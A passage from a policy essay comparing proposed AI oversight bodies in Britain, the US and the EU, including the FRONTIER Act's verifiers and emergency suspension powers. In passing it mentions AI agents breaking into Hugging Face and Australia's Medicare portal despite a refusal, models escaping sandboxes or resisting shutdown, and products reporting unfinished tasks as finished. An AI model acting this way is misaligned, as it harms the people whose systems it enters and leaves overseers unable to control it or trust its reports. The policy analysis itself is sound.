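Contradictions in guidance are easier to test for because the test doesn't need many real cases. Researchers could write 100 imaginary cases and ask independent lawyers what each regulator's published guidance requires in each one. If the answers conflicted in 20 cases before a merger and in eight afterwards, the doctrine would have become more consistent. The lawyers should also record how many cases the guidance doesn't cover, because a regulator could remove every contradiction by withdrawing its guidance.

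The time between the first credible report of a new danger and the first binding rule on it measures adaptability. Dangers that still have no rule must also count, because an average of these times leaves them out. Suppose one agency writes rules on two of ten new dangers within a year and ignores the other eight, while a second agency writes rules on all ten, taking three years on average. The first agency's average would look at least three times as good. Researchers could avoid this by also counting how many dangers still had no rule after, say, five years.

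Measuring accuracy requires a separate count of harm, such as how often AI agents that passed a required test later broke into other people's systems. Governments would need to start collecting all these figures before they create or merge a regulator, because the figures are very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

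## The AI regulators proposed in 2025 and 2026

Legislators are choosing designs for AI oversight before anyone has collected such figures. Most of the proposed bodies exist only in bills and committee reports, but readers can still compare them by asking who would receive a case, who would write the test, who could change the test later, and who would hear an appeal. The names of the bodies are a poor guide to the answers. The British proposal for a "single" regulator involves two bodies, and the main American bill would leave most of the testing to private organisations.

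### A British regulator for every kind of AI harm

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI body with its own statute. It complained that British law mostly applies to AI once somebody puts it to use, so the responsibility falls on users instead of designers. Mondaq published a summary of the report, which lists the powers that the committee wants the new body to have:

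- approving high-risk uses before anyone deploys them;
- banning a system, or ordering a company to withdraw it, if the risks are unacceptable;
- writing binding codes of practice and punishing companies that break them;
- ordering remedies for individuals, at a cost they can afford.

Officials would then have applications to approve or refuse, which no British regulator has now, and the reasons they gave could develop into doctrine. They could revise a code when agents changed, though Parliament might keep control of the categories of risk. Parliament would also have to decide who hears appeals. A tribunal that can reconsider the evidence writes part of the doctrine, whereas judges who check only whether a decision was lawful mostly leave it to the regulator.

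Safety would be only one of the new body's goals, so it wouldn't strictly be a dedicated safety regulator. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, but it also wants to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control. Rejected loan applicants would far outnumber escaped AI agents, and the two problems have little in common apart from the technology. If 10,000 people complained each year and each complaint took an official two days, handling them would take about 90 full-time staff. The risk of an agent escaping wouldn't generate complaints beforehand. The multitask model suggests that managers would keep moving staff to the complaints unless the statute protected a budget for rarer dangers.

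The committee's other recommendation is to give the AI Security Institute its own statute and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for testing. The specialists in frontier models would then not have to handle the complaints. But two bodies would examine the same model, and Parliament would need to decide what happens if the institute finds a model dangerous and the regulator wants to allow it. If the regulator had to publish its reasons for disagreeing, other developers could at least learn from the dispute.

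Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines. "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines regulator", she said, according to Computer Weekly. The FDA's history suggests that her comparison supports having specialists who can refuse approval more than it supports putting them in a separate body.

The Information Commissioner's Office took a different view. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The office may well be right about privacy, its own field, but its answer doesn't help with an agent that breaks into a computer holding no personal data. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told the committee they would welcome more uniform rules worldwide. A British regulator couldn't provide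 those alone, though it could publish its reasons for other countries to copy.

By late November, the government's deadline for replying to the committee had passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group had joined others in writing to the prime minister. The single regulator is still only a recommendation.

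### An American pause until an agency opens

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government set up a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

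Developers would want such an agency to open and would probably give it whatever evidence it asked for. The FDA similarly gained much of its influence over drug trials because companies couldn't reach the market without its approval. But the pause would put the agency's first officials under great pressure. Every month they spent designing a good test would hold up the industry for another month, and the public would see the delay much more clearly than it would see a weak test. Critics of the NRC, which has been open for half a century, also complain that it holds up its industry.

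The bill's definition of superintelligence would settle some of what the regulator would otherwise decide. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would arguably qualify already. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by showing that its model fails one. Officials could adapt their own doctrine as models changed, but only Congress could change a definition in the statute.

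Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, has built on this proposal with a plan for an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reports of breaches. He would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Congress could give the agency an independent budget and staff, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably couldn't protect the agency's leaders from dismissal if they had the power to enforce the ban.

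Other bills would let courts develop safety doctrine without a regulator. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let people sue the operators and developers of agents that hack them. If Hugging Face sued under such a law, a court might have to decide what a careful developer does to isolate an agent, and later developers would study the ruling. A harmed company could sue without waiting for officials to act. But a court can act only after the harm has happened, and private settlements produce no ruling.

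### An office that one line would create

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, according to the bill's record, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the introduction to June, but they may have confused the bill with the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft that the two sponsors published on 4 June.

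The June draft would have relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models with the developers' agreement. The draft would have given CAISI its first statute and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI and gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

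*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary's position in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without the Senate's approval, which every other under secretary in the department needs. The bill authorises no budget for the office. It also gives the office no special power to pay experts more, although the June draft gave CAISI that power. Officials could charge fees, but only to cover the cost of registering developers.

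The under secretary would still have a great deal to do. Within 180 days the office would have to write rules on three subjects:

- what a developer's safety framework (its written plan for managing catastrophic risks) must contain at a minimum;
- how private organisations can get and keep a licence to assess developers;
- which changes to a model or a framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

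The FDA took almost eight years to produce a valid definition of a good drug trial, even though it already had drug reviewers. An office that had to hire its first employees and publish three sets of rules within six months would probably copy most of the rules from developers' existing practices. The bill makes copying easy because it directs developers to build "widely-accepted" approaches into their frameworks. It also requires the under secretary to review the minimum requirements every year, so a bad first version could be corrected.

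The office can't adapt all of the rules. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, 10²⁵, the law wouldn't cover it unless Congress amended it.

Developers would publish a report on a model's risks when they released it, but they would not need the under secretary's approval for the release. Most cases that reached the office would be incident reports, which developers would have to send within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that a "critical safety incident" had happened.

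The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how much officials would have to decide. The agent killed nobody and stole no model weights, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it counted as "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. One official might think an agent that ignores a refusal is out of control, while another might think OpenAI kept control as long as staff could switch the agent off. Under the first interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 15 August, three days after the latest date its security team could have recorded it. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September. The under secretary could define the term in a rule or let a definition develop through the reports. But developers would learn little from the reports about what counts as loss of control, because the bill requires the office to publish only anonymous summaries of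 them.

Under the bill, the under secretary would write the rules, but the U.S. attorney general would sue companies that broke them. Any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could also sue, though a federal case would suspend a state case about the same violations. Without a federal case, courts in different states could interpret "loss of control" differently, as they once did with the patent statute.

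Two other designs put specialists inside a general department. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and the energy secretary would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Testing before writing the rules makes sense, because officials would know more about the dangers by the time they had to define them. The Energy Department also runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets. But it inherited the research and promotion work of the Atomic Energy Commission and still exists partly to advance technology.

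New York chose its Department of Financial Services to house the office that will oversee the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models. The department examines banks and insurers, so its managers know how to get records from reluctant companies. HSE's experience with tower blocks suggests that this skill won't be enough unless the office also has people who understand the models.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

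The FRONTIER Act gives its strongest power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could reject the advice. An official who promotes the American AI industry would therefore also decide when to suspend its work. Bengio warned Canada's parliament against this arrangement.

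A catastrophic risk, in the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or evading control. An order would go through these stages:

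| Stage | How long | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order, on a preliminary judgement | Up to 45 days | A hearing officer whom the secretary chooses; courts only on constitutional grounds |
| Final order, with written reasons | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | The federal trial court in Washington, then the appeals court there |

Sending every appeal to one court should keep the doctrine consistent. Its judges hear a wider range of cases than those on the Federal Circuit, so they are less likely to overlook other areas of law. They would overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves most judgements about danger to the secretary.

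Judges would probably have to decide early what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If a model had a real chance of causing a disaster in the next five years, the secretary could argue that the *risk* is present today, even if the disaster isn't close. The developer would reply that "imminent" must add something, or Congress wouldn't have used it. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would choose the best reading themselves. The secretary's power would be fairly broad under the secretary's reading and very narrow under the developer's.

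Two details of the bill would discourage the secretary from building doctrine. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making a finding. That duty doesn't apply if the department has published none, which gives the secretary a reason not to publish any. The bill also doesn't require the secretary to publish provisional orders, which go only to the developer and to committees of Congress. If the secretary rescinded an order because the developer had fixed the problem, the secretary would have to publish the reasons for rescinding it, with secrets removed. But if the order lapsed after 45 days, other developers might never learn what the secretary had objected to.

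The bill would, however, prevent rival doctrines within the federal government by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That could conflict with Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. Unless Congress added a reference to the FRONTIER Act to Lieu's bill, a developer could argue during the emergency that the shutdown order was invalid.

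Overlaps like this are likely because Congress divides AI among several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. Since the November elections, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Committees that protect their jurisdictions this way tend to give new powers to the departments they already oversee.

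### Verifiers that choose their own tests

Under the FRONTIER Act, private bodies called independent verification organisations, licensed by the under secretary, would make most decisions about whether a developer is safe enough. Each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations. The verifier would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

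The statute gives every verifier the same standard, which requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is much weaker than ALARP. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to society, its expected harm is $100 million, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that harm. ALARP would require the developer to buy the safeguard, since it would prevent $50 million of harm. The American standard wouldn't, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. It also lacks HSE's upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that HSE would reject whatever the benefits.

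Verifiers would choose how to apply the standard. An organisation seeking a verifier's licence would submit its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Fathom praised the bill partly because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Verifiers could compete to improve their methods, which is a kind of percolation.

The same freedom could lead two verifiers to opposite results. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the model is again worth $1 billion. One verifier tests the agent in a sandbox and estimates the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes. The other runs a supervised trial on the real internet and estimates the chance at 1 in 500, so the expected harm is $2 billion and the model fails. Both have applied the statute correctly, and both may have used methods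 that the under secretary approved.

Developers would also choose their verifier, much as American banks can choose between state and federal supervisors. A developer would have an obvious reason to pick the one that relied on sandboxes. To counter this, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it assessed turn out not to be safe enough. But disasters are rare, so this threat may not deter lenient verifiers. Suppose a lenient verifier has three clients, each with a 1% chance of a disaster every year. There is a 74% chance that none of them has one over ten years.

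A verifier could also protect its licence by recommending every fix it can think of. Its licence would be safe if it had identified the weakness that led to an accident and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A report with 200 recommendations would cover the verifier against most accidents, but the developer would learn very little about which recommendations mattered. Lawsuits would do little to discourage this, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all claims except those for deaths or serious injuries that they caused by wilful misconduct.

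It isn't clear whether a developer would have to follow the verifier's recommendations. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill lists penalties for a developer that hires no verifier, withholds access or misses a report, but no explicit penalty for one that rejects the recommendations. The under secretary's rules might still make some corrections compulsory. If the danger looked imminent, the verifier would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

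The under secretary is the only person who could reconcile the verifiers' methods, and the bill provides some tools for it:

- minimum requirements that every assessment must meet;
- panels of experts on particular risks, to advise on licences;
- new assessments at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings;
- revocation of a licence when technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete.

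The power to order new assessments is probably the most valuable. Officials could ask a second verifier to examine a model that the first had passed. A similar arrangement in American banking exposed lenient state examiners. If officials did this for every large developer, they would soon see which verifiers were consistently more lenient or stricter than the others. They could then make the better method a minimum requirement. This last step makes percolation worthwhile, and no one in the patent courts took it regularly.

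But the bill doesn't require the under secretary to compare the reports, and an office with few staff might simply file them. Outsiders could do some of the comparison, since developers would have to publish the reports with secrets removed. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. A developer could black out the method to protect trade secrets or its own safeguards, which would make the published report less useful, but the under secretary could review a redaction that seemed too broad.

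### State laws and a federal floor

American states have already passed laws on frontier models, and the July bill would override parts of them. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

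One difficulty is timing, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while the federal rules could take six months to write. The largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the under secretary had licensed the first one with room for a client. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Without that change, there could be little state or federal doctrine for 18 months or more.

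Trahan has since rewritten this part. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that replaces the ban with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress.

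Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide whether state or federal law is more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours, but only if an agent has injured someone, while federal law allows 72 hours and covers any loss of control. The state law requires faster reporting, but the federal law is broader. A court that compared them clause by clause might make developers obey the stricter part of each, while a court that compared them as a whole would have to choose one law. Congress could avoid years of litigation by giving the question to the under secretary and telling the office how to compare the laws.

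The argument over a floor mostly repeats the argument over percolation. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to freezing state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year period comes from the June draft, and the July bill had no time limit.

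Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, replied that inconsistent rules burden small companies most. He cited laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict collecting the data needed to do so. The fragmentation research supports him on costs, at least in general. His association also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure doesn't show which rules would make people safer, and nearly all of it is extra tax revenue that the association's own economist expects from faster use of AI.

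A floor could combine the two positions if officials used it well. States would try stricter rules, and at the yearly review the under secretary could adopt the ones that worked. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the third speaker in the debate, similarly wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them. Most states would have too few incidents to show which rule prevented more of them. But officials could learn fairly quickly whether companies can meet a 24-hour deadline, or whether a reporting form produces useful answers.

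### Models in one place, uses in another

Under the EU's AI Act, as originally adopted in 2024, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. If the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, the AI Office can supervise the product too.

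This is close to the division that people who favour an AI agency usually want, and it makes specialists responsible for risks that come from the model. The difficult cases are problems that appear in products but originate in the model. If products in Ireland, Poland and Spain all report unfinished tasks as finished, each country's officials may blame the company that built the product, when the fault lies in a model that all three products share. The AI Office could find the pattern if the three authorities sent it detailed enough reports.

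Appeals follow the same division. A developer fined by the Commission can appeal to the EU's courts, while a company that disagrees with a national authority goes to that country's courts. National judges can ask the EU's Court of Justice what the Act means, so that court can settle conflicting interpretations. It usually takes more than a year to answer, which is a long time for a question about AI agents. The European AI Board, where national officials meet, can recommend a common interpretation sooner but can't impose it.

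A national authority may also go easy on a large software company that its country depends on, as American state examiners did on banks when local unemployment was high. The AI Office is probably under less of this pressure because it answers to the whole EU. This is a reason to keep the tests for models in Brussels, and for the AI Office to compare how national authorities treat similar products.

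Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum involves much less change. It receives no cases and writes no binding tests. Each of its four members keeps its own statutes and routes of appeal. The forum could still help them agree on facts they all need, such as how often a particular model escapes from a sandbox. But if Ofcom and the ICO disagreed about whether that rate was low enough, the forum couldn't settle it. It also can't help with dangers that none of its members has the power to regulate.

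Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a compromise in which Parliament would create an independent central body with strong powers, but each regulator would still write the tests for its own field. The central body could lead the forum, make sure that regulators put AI principles into their plans, and check that they had enough resources. The EHRC would probably have welcomed a body with the authority to report that its budget was too small. To deal with the breaches of 2026, the proposal would also need to assign someone to write the test for containing an agent before any hospital or bank buys it.

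### The designs against the four tests

The table below applies the tests of consistency, accuracy, adaptability and durability to these designs. "E" marks a judgement based on evidence, nearly always from another field, and "A" marks one based only on reasoning about the design. The Commerce Department row uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The evidence is strongest on consistency and accuracy. Almost no entry on adaptability or durability is based on a comparable case, so those entries deserve much less confidence.

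| Design | Consistency | Accuracy | Adaptability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single British body | Good, as in merged financial supervisors (E) | At risk if routine cases crowd out rare dangers, as at the NRC before 1979 (E) | Officials can revise codes, but a single interpreter can keep a bad test for decades (E) | A statute protects it better than the institute has now (A) |
| American agency, with a pause until it opens | Good, with one body deciding (A) | Developers have a strong reason to supply evidence, as drug companies did (E) | Weak where the statute fixes the definitions (A) | Weak if a president can replace its leaders (A) |
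| Under secretary in the Commerce Department | Good on emergencies, weaker on penalties (A) | Doubtful with few specialists, as with British tower blocks (E) | Yearly reviews help, but the threshold can only rise (A) | Better than CAISI, which has no statute (A) |
| Licensed private verifiers | Poor unless officials compare them, as with American bank examiners (E) | Doubtful if developers supply the evidence and choose who checks it, as Boeing partly did (E) | Good, since verifiers can change their methods (A) | Unclear, because methods belong to companies that may close (A) |
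| EU division between models and uses | Good on models, weaker on uses (A) | Good if authorities share detailed reports (A) | Slow where a question needs a court (A) | Fairly good, since no single government can abolish it (A) |
| Cooperation between existing regulators | Weak, since nobody can settle a disagreement (A) | Good in fields the staff know, as at HSE (E) | Poor for dangers outside every member's powers (A) | Good, since each regulator has other work and its own allies (A) |
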